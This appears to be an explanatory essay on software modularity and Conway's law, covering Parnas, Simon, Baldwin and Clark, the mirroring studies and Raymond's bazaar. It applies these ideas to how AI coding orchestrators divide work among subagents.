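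A class project gives some evidence that people can work independently from such specifications. Parnas divided 20 students into five groups of four and gave each group one module. Each student wrote a separate version from the group's specification, so the versions could be combined into 1,024 different programs. The class tested 25 of these combinations and made them work, which Parnas calls unprecedented. His phrase is "made to work", so some combinations may have needed repairs. The students also started with specifications that somebody else had worked out.

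### Systems that nearly come apart

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon had already given a more general reason to think that people can work on the parts of a complex system separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm after several hours, while the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building will have almost the same temperature. Someone studying one room can therefore ignore the others over a few hours, and over several days needs to consider only their average temperatures.

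Someone working on a good module can similarly ignore the other modules for a while and then rely on a summary of them, the interface. But small leaks between parts matter more in programs, which can fail because of one connection between modules even when there are very few. A little heat passing through a wall changes a room's temperature slightly, while a single wrong assumption about a price can make every bill wrong.

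Simon also argues that systems made of stable parts are much quicker to build. In his example, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 pieces and often have to stop to answer the telephone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart. Hora puts ten pieces together to make a small unit, ten small units to make a larger one and ten larger units to make the watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

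Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 pieces without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 units (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, probability of success. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora.

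That is roughly twice the correct figure, because Simon counted only five pieces of work for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take ten. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, adding *n* pieces in a row without one takes on average

((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*

additions. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million additions per watch and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon warned against taking the numbers seriously, and the advantage is enormous either way.

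In software, Hora's small unit corresponds to a module that a worker can finish and test separately. If an agent fails halfway through a job, a project with such modules loses only the work on one module. But in the story of the watchmakers, somebody has already done the difficult part, which was designing a watch that holds together in groups of ten. Simon says that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but very rare among all imaginable systems, so a designer can't expect a program to be nearly decomposable by default.

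### Design rules

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry at Harvard Business School, developed these ideas into an economic theory in *Design Rules* (2000). Design rules are decisions made in advance that every module must obey. They let people who had no part in the original design build things that fit it, according to notes on the book from the podcast The Innovation Show. IBM's System/360 had such rules for connecting its components, and other companies followed them to make compatible equipment, such as disk drives, without IBM's permission.

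Baldwin and Clark distinguish visible decisions, which other modules depend on, from hidden decisions, which affect only one module. A designer should settle the visible decisions early, while the people working on a module can make its hidden decisions later and change them freely.

A design structure matrix shows which parts of a design depend on which others. The matrix below describes an imaginary shop program with five parts. A 1 means that the part in the row depends on the part in the column, so a change to the column's part may force a change to the row's part. By convention, each part also counts as depending on itself.

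| | Prices | Catalogue | Discounts | Checkout | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Catalogue** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Discounts** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Checkout** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reports** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No other part depends on Reports, so all its decisions are hidden. Three other parts depend on Prices, so some of its decisions must be visible. Prices and Discounts depend on each other, perhaps because the price table has a column for every type of discount and the discount rules read that table. If two agents worked on these parts, each could keep forcing the other to start again.

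A design rule can break this loop. Suppose somebody decides in advance that Prices will have one function to read a price and another to change it, and will store nothing about discounts. Discounts still depends on Prices, but Prices no longer depends on Discounts, so the 1 in the first row under Discounts becomes a 0.

Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2013), in *Hidden Structure*, use such a matrix to measure how far changes could spread through a system. They include indirect dependencies. Reports depends on Checkout, which depends on Prices, so a change in Prices could eventually affect Reports. Propagation cost is the number of direct and indirect dependencies, including each part's dependence on itself, divided by *N*², where *N* is the number of parts. It equals the average share of the system that a change in one part could affect.

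In the original matrix, Prices and Discounts each depend on two parts. Catalogue and Checkout each depend on three, and Reports depends on four. The total is 14, so the propagation cost is 14/25, or 56%. With the design rule, Prices depends only on itself and Catalogue depends on two parts, which reduces the total to 12 and the propagation cost to 48%.

The reduction looks small because the measure counts every path a change might take, regardless of how much each interface hides. If Prices starts storing copies of prices and clears them correctly, no other part has to change, but the matrix still shows four other parts as exposed. The matrix also omits any dependency nobody has noticed. Propagation cost is therefore useful as a warning that changes could spread widely, but it doesn't measure how well a program hides information.

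Baldwin and colleagues also used the matrices to study 1,286 releases of 17 real programs, counting a dependency when, for instance, one file used a function from another. In an early version of the Mozilla web browser, 561 files, a third of the total, depended on each other directly or indirectly. A change in any one of them could affect 1,009 files. A large commercial program had a similar score on a standard measure of coupling, but its largest group of mutually dependent files made up only 3.5% of the program. The architects' arrangement of files into folders did not reveal this difference. Between 70 and 80% of the releases had one dominant group like Mozilla's, and its files often belonged to several modules. An orchestrator that divides a program by its folders could easily give such files to different subagents.

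### The value of trying each module separately

Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, say that dividing a system into modules serves to manage complexity, let people work in parallel and prepare for an uncertain future. They can put a value on the third purpose. If a new version of a module is worse than the old one, the designer can keep the old one. A designer who replaces the whole system at once has to accept the new system's bad parts along with its good ones.

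In slightly simplified notation, the expected gain from making *k* new versions of a module is

*s* × *Q*(*k*) − *c* × *k* − *Z*.

Here *s* is the standard deviation of a new version's effect on the value of the system. *Q*(*k*) is the expected gain, in units of *s*, from making *k* new versions and choosing the best, or keeping the old version if none is better. If the results follow a normal distribution centred on the old version's value, *Q*(1) is about 0.40 and *Q*(2) about 0.68. Each new version costs *c*, and *Z* is the cost of changing other modules that depend on visible decisions in this one. In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) estimate the value of a modular design by adding the gains from all its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture.

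Suppose that redesigning a whole program costs $20,000 and that the effect on its value has a standard deviation of $100,000. One attempt has an expected gain of 0.40 × $100,000 − $20,000, or $20,000. Now suppose the program has four equal, independent modules that each cost $5,000 to redesign. Because variances add, each module has a standard deviation of $50,000. If *Z* is zero, one attempt at a module has an expected gain of 0.40 × $50,000 − $5,000, or $15,000, and one attempt at each of the four gains $60,000. Creating the modular architecture is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than the difference of $40,000. With two attempts, the expected gains are $28,000 for the whole program and $96,000 for the four modules. But if a new version of one module forced $25,000 of changes elsewhere, a single attempt at that module would lose $10,000 on average.

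AI agents make each attempt cheaper, so this reasoning seems to favour modular designs even more strongly than before. But the inputs are hard to obtain. Somebody has to estimate *s* before doing the work, and parts of programs, unlike company shares, have no price history from which to calculate it. Somebody also has to judge which version is best. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, another paper on the method, lists the ability to rank the results as one of its conditions.

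A more basic problem is that the formula adds up the gains as if the best versions of each module also worked best together. Brooks's idea of conceptual integrity implies that this is often false, as with the copy and move commands that take file names in different orders. A design rule could require the same order, but only if somebody thought of it beforehand.

Tests of the theory on software have to start from a known design. In *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) applied the matrices and option calculations to Parnas's keyword index, and their results agreed with his conclusions. The agreement shows that the two theories are compatible, but it is weak evidence that either can predict how a real project will go, because Parnas chose the example to make his point.

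### The module guide for the A-7E

Parnas and his colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory applied information hiding to a much larger program, the flight software of the A-7E, a Navy attack aircraft. Such software has many arbitrary details that must all be right, such as the format in which each instrument sends its readings, and too many modules for a programmer to look through them all. Parnas, Clements and Weiss, in *The Modular Structure of Complex Systems* (1985), proposed a module guide, a document that arranges the modules in a tree according to what they hide, to help people find the parts they need to understand without reading about the others.

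The A-7E guide has three main branches. The hardware-hiding modules contain whatever would have to change if the Navy replaced the computer or a device connected to it. The behaviour-hiding modules contain whatever would have to change if the Navy wanted the software to do something different, such as show other information to the pilot. The third branch contains decisions the designers made for their own reasons, such as the choice of an algorithm. If the Navy replaced the instrument that measures altitude, a programmer would go to the hardware branch, then the modules for devices, and then the module for that instrument.

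These branches show how broad Parnas's idea of a secret is. Cunningham complains that programmers often take information hiding to mean only hiding data, when a module's secret can be any aspect of the system that might change, including a device or a requirement.

An agent could use such a guide as a programmer would, and keep most of its context window for the module it has to change. The guide would also help an orchestrator decide what to put in each brief. But it records boundaries that experienced engineers had already chosen, in a field where they could predict many of the changes, such as the replacement of aircraft instruments.

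### Changes and assumptions that cross the boundaries

Other changes are harder to predict. Suppose the owners of the keyword index want every entry to show a page number. The input module has to read the number, line storage has to keep it, the circular shifter has to connect it with each shift and the output module has to print it. This change affects four of the six modules, although the design confined each of Parnas's five changes to one. Such surprises are likely if Brooks was right that users can't fully specify a program before they have tried it. Parnas lists unnoticed assumptions among the reasons why information hiding is harder than it looks, and he cites a "major flaw" in his own keyword index.

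Some requirements, which engineers call cross-cutting concerns, affect almost every module from the start. Security is a common one. A company may require that passwords never appear in its log files, which record what a program has done. One module could do all the logging and remove any passwords, but passwords could still appear if even one agent writes to a log file some other way.

Speed is another. If a web page has to load within 200 milliseconds and five modules run one after another, taking 60 milliseconds each, every module may seem fast enough to its maker, but the page takes 300. Somebody has to divide the 200 milliseconds among the modules and revise the shares when a module can't meet its own.

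Information hiding can also make a program slower. Parnas noted that his modules would call each other much more often than modules in the step-based design, and that each call takes time. He suggested a tool that would insert one module's code directly into another, and many modern compilers do something like this. This saves much of the time spent on calls, but a compiler is unlikely to produce a faster method that depends on two modules sharing their data.

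Modules can also work well separately and fail together because their makers assumed different things. In *Architectural Mismatch* (1995), David Garlan, Robert Allen and John Ockerbloom of Carnegie Mellon University describe trying to build a system from four existing pieces of software: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces and two packages for communication between programs. They expected the job to take six months and one person-year, but their first working version took two years and nearly five person-years, and it was large and slow. One reason was that three of the pieces each contained a main loop, the code that waits for something to happen and decides what to do next, and these loops were incompatible.

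Parnas's definition of an interface covers such assumptions, but a programmer can't write down an assumption they haven't noticed. An orchestrator that plans all the modules of a new program may avoid some of these clashes by choosing one main loop for all of them. It will have more difficulty with the libraries and older programs that most software relies on, because their makers never planned for this combination.

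### Choosing the boundaries

Parnas advises designers to start with a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design a module to hide each one. He does not say who should write this list or how they can know what belongs on it. For the keyword index, the designer had to know that the lines might not fit in memory, that packing characters together saves space but takes more time, and that a program can postpone some of its sorting. None of this is in the description of what the program should do, and Parnas knew it from experience with other programs.

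Designers without that experience can sometimes reuse boundaries chosen by people who have it. Parnas wants researchers to publish standard designs for common types of program, so that others don't have to work them out again. AI models are trained on a vast number of existing programs and may already be able to suggest sensible boundaries for an online shop or a compiler, though that doesn't guarantee that the code they write will be modular. For a new type of program, neither a person nor an AI has a standard design to copy, and either would have to guess some of the likely changes by predicting what users will want.

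Brooks gave a master architect the job of choosing the boundaries. Parnas's theory doesn't require a single person, and a group could agree on the list. But whoever chooses has to look at the parts together, and again when a change such as the page numbers affects several of them. Information hiding lets a designer tell each worker much less, but the designer still has to know just as much. The agent writing the alphabetizer can ignore how line storage packs its characters only because somebody who understood both modules worked out that this was safe.

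## Conway's claim that a system copies its makers' communication

Parnas treated a module as a responsibility that somebody takes on, so dividing a program also divides the people working on it. Melvin Conway, who had worked on compilers, asked how an existing division of people affects the design they produce. He concluded in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organisations can only produce designs that copy their own communication structures. He applied this to any group that designs something, including a committee drafting a law. The *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because, as Conway recalls, he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* printed it instead, and Brooks later named the claim Conway's law.

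### The argument from two graphs

Conway draws a system as a graph in which each point is a part and each line joins two parts that work together. He draws the organisation the same way, with a point for each design group and a line between any two groups that communicate.

Some group designed each part, so every point in the system's graph has a matching group. If two parts work together, their designers must have agreed on an interface, so a line joins the two groups. Otherwise the designers had nothing to agree on, and no line joins them. The two graphs therefore have the same shape, unless one group designed several parts, in which case the organisation's graph merges those parts into one point. Mathematicians call this kind of structure-preserving match a homomorphism.

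Suppose one group designs an online shop's catalogue, another its checkout and a third its stock records. The checkout group has agreed with the catalogue group on how to look up a product, and with the stock group on how to reserve one. The organisation's graph and the program's graph each have three points and two lines, with the checkout in the middle. If the checkout group also took over the catalogue, the organisation's graph would shrink to two points and one line, although the program would still have three parts.

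Conway's best-known evidence comes from a research company that had eight people to write compilers for two languages, COBOL and ALGOL. After estimating the difficulty of each job, the company put five people on COBOL and three on ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

It is a good story but weak evidence. The company assigned more people to the job that looked bigger, and a bigger job might have needed more phases no matter who did it. The story also shows only that the number of phases matched the number of people, not who talked to whom.

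### What counts as negotiation

The argument depends on the claim that if two groups' parts work together, the groups must have negotiated an agreement. Conway grants in his third footnote that the claim "may be trivial, hinging on the definition of meaningful negotiation". If any shared assumption counts as negotiation, groups whose parts work together have negotiated by definition, and no evidence could count against the law.

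If negotiation means that the groups dealt with each other directly, the law can be false, and published standards are an exception to it. The companies that made disk drives for IBM's System/360 never had to speak to IBM's engineers. Counting IBM's design rules as communication would remove the exception, but it would also mean that everyone who has read the same document is in communication. The law would then be of little use for explaining how an organisation limits its designs.

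The footnote also suggests a more useful reading, that one design group almost never compromises its design for another unless it absolutely has to. This is a claim about behaviour that could turn out to be wrong. It implies that a connection is likely to be missing or poor if it needs a concession that nobody can require.

The other half of the argument also has a gap, because two groups may have talked a great deal and then decided to keep their parts separate. In the imaginary shop program with a loop between Prices and Discounts, people had to discuss both parts before agreeing that Prices would store nothing about discounts. That discussion removed a dependency, so a graph of the finished program would show fewer connections as a result of their communication.

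Conway's proof also covers only intended connections. Parts can affect each other without any agreement, as the stored prices and the bulk price update did in the shop with the wrong price. Softpanorama's *Conway law*, a commentary on the article, gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost because one team used US customary units and another used metric. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, call such connections latent dependencies. If two groups don't communicate, their parts may have no connection, which can be harmless, or a connection that nobody has checked.

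### How delegation rules out designs

Conway also makes a stronger claim that doesn't depend on the proof. Whoever sets up the design groups must already have a rough idea of the system to know which groups to create. Each group then receives a limited scope. A design that cuts across those scopes becomes hard to pursue because the people who would have to work it out have no reason or opportunity to talk. Every further delegation narrows the choice of designs again. Conway concludes that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased".

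In the online shop example, the catalogue would be more useful if it showed whether a product is in stock. The simplest method is for the catalogue to read the stock records directly, but the catalogue group and the stock group don't communicate. The catalogue group will probably leave the feature out or ask the checkout group to pass the information along. Customers may then learn that a product has sold out only when they try to pay. Whoever set up the groups made the better design unlikely before anyone had thought of it or compared it with the alternative.

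Conway also explains why delegation tends to happen too early. The first designer is tempted to delegate when the system becomes almost too complex to understand. Conway considers this the turning point of a project, because the designer must either simplify the system until it is comprehensible again or lose control of it. Managers have their own reasons to delegate. A manager who misses a deadline while some staff are idle looks negligent, and a manager's prestige often grows with the size of the budget. Accountants encourage the mistake by treating two people for a year as roughly equal to a hundred people for a week. Conway argues that the two groups can't have the same communication structure, so they will design different systems. He thinks the two people, if well chosen, will design the better one.

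Conway argues that large systems disintegrate during development in three steps. First, too many people join the design. Second, because the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the number of people, managers restrict communication, often to a chain of command in which everyone has one superior and at most about seven subordinates. Third, the design takes on the structure of the communication that remains.

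The history of OS/360 fits the beginning of this account well. Brooks gave the specifications to 150 people partly because they would otherwise have had nothing to do. Conway thought the most common cause of poor designs was probably "the availability of a design organization in need of work".

Conway's remedy is to organise people according to their need to communicate. But that need depends on the current design, and the first design is almost never the best. He therefore recommends keeping organisations small and easy to restructure. This advice is hard to follow for a company that has departments, managers and careers to protect.

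### Does mirroring occur?

Researchers use the term "mirroring" for a match between communication and technical dependencies. Mirroring alone doesn't show that communication shaped the system, as Conway claimed. The organisation theorist James Thompson had argued in 1967 that firms should group people with interdependent tasks together, so the work could equally well shape the organisation.

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of mirroring in software, cars, aircraft, computer chips and other industries. They counted people as connected if they communicated, worked in the same place or had the same employer. Of these studies, 68 asked whether mirroring occurs:

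| Setting | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industries (50 studies) | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects (18 studies) | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

Mirroring is therefore common in firms but far from a law. Three of the four exceptions among firms concerned software, although most of the software firms in the review did show mirroring. The results for open projects, most of which also produced software, were very different. In five of the ten exceptions among these projects, people formed short-lived groups to work closely on one problem. Colfer and Baldwin don't regard these groups as a real contradiction, because the members communicated heavily while they worked together. In four other exceptions, the core developers contributed to many modules, and Colfer and Baldwin considered the tenth study flawed.

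Studies of this kind usually observe one organisation and one product. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) instead compared pairs of programs that did the same job but came from different kinds of organisation. Volunteers scattered across many organisations and countries had written one program in each pair, and a small, dedicated team, usually inside a company, had written the other. The researchers measured each program's propagation cost, which is lower when a change in one file can affect fewer others.

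| Type of program | Loosely organised | Propagation cost | Tightly organised | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
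| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The loosely organised group's program had the lower cost in all five types, and the other program's cost was two to six times as high. If the kind of organisation made no difference, the chance of the loosely organised group's program having the lower cost every time would be 1 in 32.

Gnumeric, a spreadsheet, had a much higher propagation cost than the other volunteer projects, so the researchers looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people had made about 70%. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost was below 1%, the most active person had made less than 7%. Gnumeric's makers were in effect a small team, which fits Conway's claim. But another spreadsheet, StarCalc, had the highest propagation cost among the tightly organised products, so spreadsheets may just be hard to divide.

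The differences are large, but the study can't show that communication caused them. MacCormack and colleagues discuss three possible explanations. Engineers who sit together can easily use each other's code, so their programs may become entangled without anyone planning it. Founders of open projects may choose modular designs to attract volunteers, or volunteers may avoid programs they would have to understand as a whole. The last explanation seems especially important because the study included only large, successful open projects, and tangled ones may have failed before they grew large enough to be included. The study also compared kinds of organisation without checking whether the people who talked to each other were the ones whose files were connected.

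At least one company has deliberately overcome Conway's supposed constraint. According to Colfer and Baldwin, outside developers rejected the early code of the Mozilla browser as too complex, and a team at Netscape then redesigned it to be more modular while keeping its functions. Conway's law therefore seems to describe a strong tendency that people can resist if they know about it and are willing to do the work.

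### Does mirroring help?

Conway's claim doesn't settle whether an organisation should copy the design of what it builds, but some single-project studies suggest that it should. MacCormack and colleagues cite a software project in which people finished tasks faster when their communication matched the dependencies between components, and a car project in which better-matched teams produced better subsystems.

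The larger body of evidence is mixed. Colfer and Baldwin found 64 studies of performance in firms, some of which contained more than one kind of result. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 studies and badly in 6, unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in 10, and partly mirrored ones did well in 20. These counts favour mirroring only slightly, and they are a poor guide to the odds of success because researchers like to study successful firms. Successes outnumbered failures by 48 to 16, and none of the studies covered a partly mirrored organisation that failed.

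All ten organisations that lacked mirroring and performed badly had divided their work before they understood how the parts affected each other. For example, Chrysler asked a supplier to develop windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee from explicit interface specifications. The supplier misunderstood some of them, the design failed, and the two companies started from scratch. The next attempt succeeded after their engineers began to meet in person and telephone each other daily.

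Mirroring can also make it hard for a firm to recognise a better design. Established makers of photolithography equipment, the machines that print circuits on chips, had organised themselves around the parts of their current product. When a rival connected the parts in a new way, these firms had difficulty seeing the advantage. Their difficulty extends Conway's point about delegation to a whole industry. *Why do product and organizational architectures misalign?* (2017) adds that engineers doing innovative work are more likely to focus on the wrong dependencies because they don't perceive the modules correctly.

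Many successful firms avoid the trap by keeping knowledge about parts they don't make. A company that assembles aircraft may buy the engines from a supplier but still employ people who understand engines, so that it notices when a change to one part affects another. In all 20 of the partly mirrored successes, some arrangement extended knowledge or cooperation beyond the division of tasks. This supports a version of Brooks's view in which many groups can make the parts if somebody knows more about each part than is needed to order it.

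Two studies are often cited as support for Conway's law, though neither tests it directly. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tried to predict which of 3,404 compiled files from Microsoft's Windows Vista, which contained more than 50 million lines of code, would be prone to failure in the six months after release. Their eight measures included how many engineers had changed a file, how many of those had left the company, and the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three-quarters of the changes.

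Of the files this model marked as failure-prone, 86.2% actually were, and it identified 84.0% of all failure-prone files. The corresponding figures for a model based on how much the code had changed were 78.6% and 79.9%. Models based on complexity, dependencies, test coverage or earlier bugs identified no more than 70% of the failure-prone files. But one of the eight "organisational" measures was the number of edits, which the code-change model also used. Difficult files may also attract more engineers and more edits, so the organisation need not have caused the failures. The result suggests that scattered responsibility is a warning sign, but Nagappan and colleagues did not compare communication with dependencies.

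Herbsleb and Grinter, researchers at Bell Labs, followed a software project split between distant sites. In *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (1999), they report that integration was the hardest part, largely because informal communication had broken down. People at different sites don't meet by chance, and they may not know whom to ask. This is a single case, and distance doesn't always cause such problems. In *Does distributed development affect software quality?* (2009), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared Windows Vista components made at one site with components made at several, and found a negligible difference in failures after release.

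### The orchestrator at the centre of a star

In AI coding products, each subagent usually reports only to the orchestrator, so the communication graph is a star with the orchestrator at the center.

Suppose an orchestrator gives five subagents the five parts of the imaginary shop program: Prices, Catalogue, Discounts, Checkout and Reports. Five subagents form ten pairs, and five of those pairs have parts that depend on each other:

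- Catalogue and Prices
- Discounts and Prices
- Checkout and Prices
- Checkout and Discounts
- Reports and Checkout

The orchestrator has to settle all five connections because none has its own line of communication. The same number of agreements is still needed, even though a star reduces the number of conversations.

If the orchestrator understands what each side needs, it can do this by fixing an interface in advance and putting it in both briefs. It can also run the subagents in order and pass each one's report to the next. The Checkout subagent then learns what the Prices subagent built, but the Prices subagent has already finished and can't easily compromise. Conway's remark about groups that refuse to compromise applies here, even though neither subagent has refused.

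The five pairs with no known dependency are more dangerous, because the orchestrator has no reason to mention them in a brief. The Catalogue subagent might display sale prices that it calculates itself. For an item that costs 100, it takes off 10% and then subtracts a voucher worth 5, which gives 85. The Discounts subagent subtracts the voucher first and gets 85.50. The customer sees one price and pays another, although each subagent's work is reasonable and passes its own tests. Catalogue and Discounts now have a connection that nobody negotiated, and only someone who compares the two parts will find it.

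Subagents have one advantage over separate groups of people. Copies of the same model have the same training, so they may well choose the same date format or function name without discussing it. Their shared habits then work like a published standard, but they don't help when the right choice depends on a request that one copy hasn't seen, as in the Ansible example.

Conway's account of disintegration also has a close parallel among AI agents. An orchestrator has good reason to delegate when its context window is filling up, which may be just when the program has become hard to grasp. Idle subagents cost nothing, unlike the 150 people at IBM, but a user who pays for speed still has reason to want many of them working.

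An orchestrator, however, can follow Conway's remedy far more easily than a company can. It can dismiss its subagents and divide the work differently within minutes, and its subagents have no departments to protect. But it still has to notice that the division is wrong, and if it reads only short summaries, it may notice as late as Chrysler did.

### Tests on teams of agents

Direct tests of mirroring among agents are scarce. The closest is by Destefanis and Aste, who recorded the messages and file operations in 1,902 runs of small programming tasks. The agents held different pieces of the specification for a single function in one task, and consecutive steps of a calculation in another.

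The work clearly affected who talked to whom. In teams of eight, the average agent had repeated exchanges with 5.5 of its seven colleagues when they shared a specification, but with only 3.0 when they worked on a chain of steps. The exact figures deserve some caution, since half the agents in these teams had no part of the work to do, and message counts for the shared specification varied greatly between sessions. The researchers fixed the tasks and observed the communication that followed, so the effect runs in the direction Thompson described, from work to communication. Testing Conway's claim would require fixing the communication and observing the system that the agents build.

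Destefanis and Aste also told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator. No hub formed around it, and the teams did not reliably succeed more often. Assigning the role in a prompt evidently doesn't create a star network, which products create by letting subagents report only to one agent. The researchers left that arrangement for later work.

Their invoice calculation, in which teams of eight agents always failed over rounding, is closer to Conway's concern. Teams of two and teams of four each succeeded in nine runs out of ten. In those teams, one agent was responsible for both the step that passed on an unrounded tax and the step that rounded the final figures. In the larger teams, two agents each knew half of the rounding rule. The number of agents changed as well as who was responsible for each step, but every failure occurred at the boundary between those two steps, so the division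 of the work is the most likely explanation.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as communication among agents. *The Specification Gap* (2026) treats the shared specification as the communication. That makes Conway's claim easier to study, since anyone can check whether an interface appears in a document, but it also brings back the problem in his footnote. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a study, not yet carried out, that would record human conversations, delegation between agents and shared context separately. It would test whether delegation and shared context help predict which parts of a program change together, after accounting for human communication. A more direct test would give several teams of agents the same requirements, let different pairs communicate in each team, and compare the designs they produce.

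## The case that a design can stay coherent without a chief designer

Conway's claim makes open-source software hard to explain. Its contributors often live in different countries, and many never speak to each other. Over half of the studies of open projects that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed found no match between communication and code. Yet many of these programs have coherent designs. Some engineers conclude that a design can stay coherent even if nobody planned it as a whole. They think it is enough that everyone can read the current code, changes are small, tests quickly show what has broken, and people keep correcting each other. If they are right, a team of AI agents might not need an orchestrator that understands the whole design.

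### Raymond's bazaar

The programmer Eric Raymond once believed, much as Brooks did, that software as complex as an operating system had to come from one expert or a small group working in isolation. He changed his mind because of Linux, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991 and thousands of part-time contributors helped build. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), Raymond compared the old method to building a cathedral and Torvalds's to a bazaar. Torvalds published new versions constantly, sometimes more than once a day, and was open to contributions from almost anyone.

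Raymond's explanation starts with debugging. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote, meaning that any bug will be easy for somebody in a large enough crowd. One bug can cause several symptoms, some of which are much easier to trace back to the cause than others. A hundred programmers can trace these symptoms all at once, whereas a single programmer has to trace them one at a time. The hundred have to report to whoever coordinates the project but hardly need to talk to each other.

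Raymond thought that Brooks had counted too many conversations. A typical open-source project has a core of one to three developers and a "halo" of testers and occasional contributors, often hundreds of them. If 3 core developers and 300 others all had to coordinate with each other, there would be 45,753 pairs. If the 3 talk among themselves and each of the 300 deals with only one of them, there are 303. This resembles the star network of an AI orchestrator and its agents, except that the people in the halo choose their own tasks and can read all the code.

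Dividing design work among many people is harder than dividing the search for bugs. Raymond's main evidence that a crowd can help with design is fetchmail, a program for collecting email that he ran to test Torvalds's methods. He had taken over an older program that both fetched and delivered messages, with a clutter of delivery options. A user named Harry Hochheiser sent him code that passed the messages to the mail software already on the user's computer. Raymond saw that this made nearly all the delivery options unnecessary, and he removed them. The program became simpler, and it could no longer lose mail when a disk filled up.

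The best design idea in fetchmail came from somebody with no responsibility for the design. But Raymond saw what the idea meant for the rest of the program, and he had already rewritten much of the code he inherited to understand it completely. Fetchmail had a chief designer who was willing to take ideas from others.

### Coordinating through the work itself

Colfer and Baldwin use the term "actionable transparency" for how people in such projects coordinate without matching their communication to the structure of the code. Contributors can see the current state of the design and act on it, so they learn from the work itself much of what they would otherwise have to ask.

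The shop program that charged the wrong price shows how this could help without the workers exchanging messages or anyone foreseeing the problem. Suppose the first worker adds the stored copies of prices and merges the change the same morning. Before writing the bulk update, the second worker reads the existing update function, sees that it clears the stored copy, and makes the new function do the same. If the second worker overlooks this, a test that looks up a price, changes it and looks it up again will fail within minutes. If nobody has written such a test, a third person who notices a wrong price can read all the code and fix it.

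Whether openness helps depends on timing. It would not have helped in the original example, because both changes were in progress at once. Small changes and frequent merging help because they shorten the period in which two workers can't see each other's work.

It also depends on agreement about what counts as a mistake. Everyone agrees that a shop shouldn't charge 100 for something that now costs 80. But contributors may not agree on how to repair the file manager whose copy and move commands take file names in different orders. One contributor might reverse the order in the copy command while another reverses it in the move command, and the orders would still differ. Either fix is sensible on its own, so somebody has to choose between them, or the contributors need a convention they already accept.

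### What Linux had besides a crowd

Linux had someone who chose which contributions to accept. Raymond himself describes Torvalds as the "gatekeeper" of a project that other people mostly developed. He doubts that the leader of such a project has to invent brilliant designs, but says it is "absolutely critical" that the leader can recognise good ones. By that account, Torvalds was a holder of the design, even though he didn't write most of the code or plan it in advance.

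The contributors also had an existing design to follow. Torvalds began with ideas and code from Minix, a small teaching system, and took the overall design from Unix, an operating system then about twenty years old. People who had never met could settle many questions by checking what Unix did. Raymond adds that open-source programmers rely heavily on the Unix traditions of modularity and information hiding, so the contributors were also using Parnas's ideas.

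Raymond doubted that the method could start a project. "It's fairly clear that one cannot code from the ground up in bazaar style," he wrote, and neither he nor Torvalds had tried. Volunteers need a program that already runs, however badly, and that they can imagine becoming good. In a 1999 piece published by LWN, a Linux news site, he went further and said that every group development starts from one good idea in one person's head.

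Raymond's best example of lasting coherence is the text editor Emacs, which hundreds of people contributed to over 15 years. Brooks could cite it just as easily, because only its author was active the whole time. Emacs also has two layers, a core that a few people built in the cathedral style and a large library of extensions that users wrote freely. Much like Baldwin and Clark's design rules, the core set the constraints that every extension had to fit.

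Raymond also argues that Linux would have collapsed under hidden bugs if having many people look at the code didn't make bugs easy to find. That doesn't follow, because a good gatekeeper or well-separated modules could also have prevented the collapse. But he corrects Brooks on an important point. Whoever holds the design can wait for other people's proposals and choose among them, instead of specifying everything before the others start.

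### The Mozilla redesign

Netscape announced in January 1998 that it would publish the code of its web browser, partly because of Raymond's essay. Raymond called this a large-scale test of the bazaar and described the result as mixed. Outsiders contributed far less to the new project, Mozilla, than its founders had hoped. For more than a year, anyone who wanted to build the program needed a licence for a commercial library, so outsiders could read the code but had trouble working on it.

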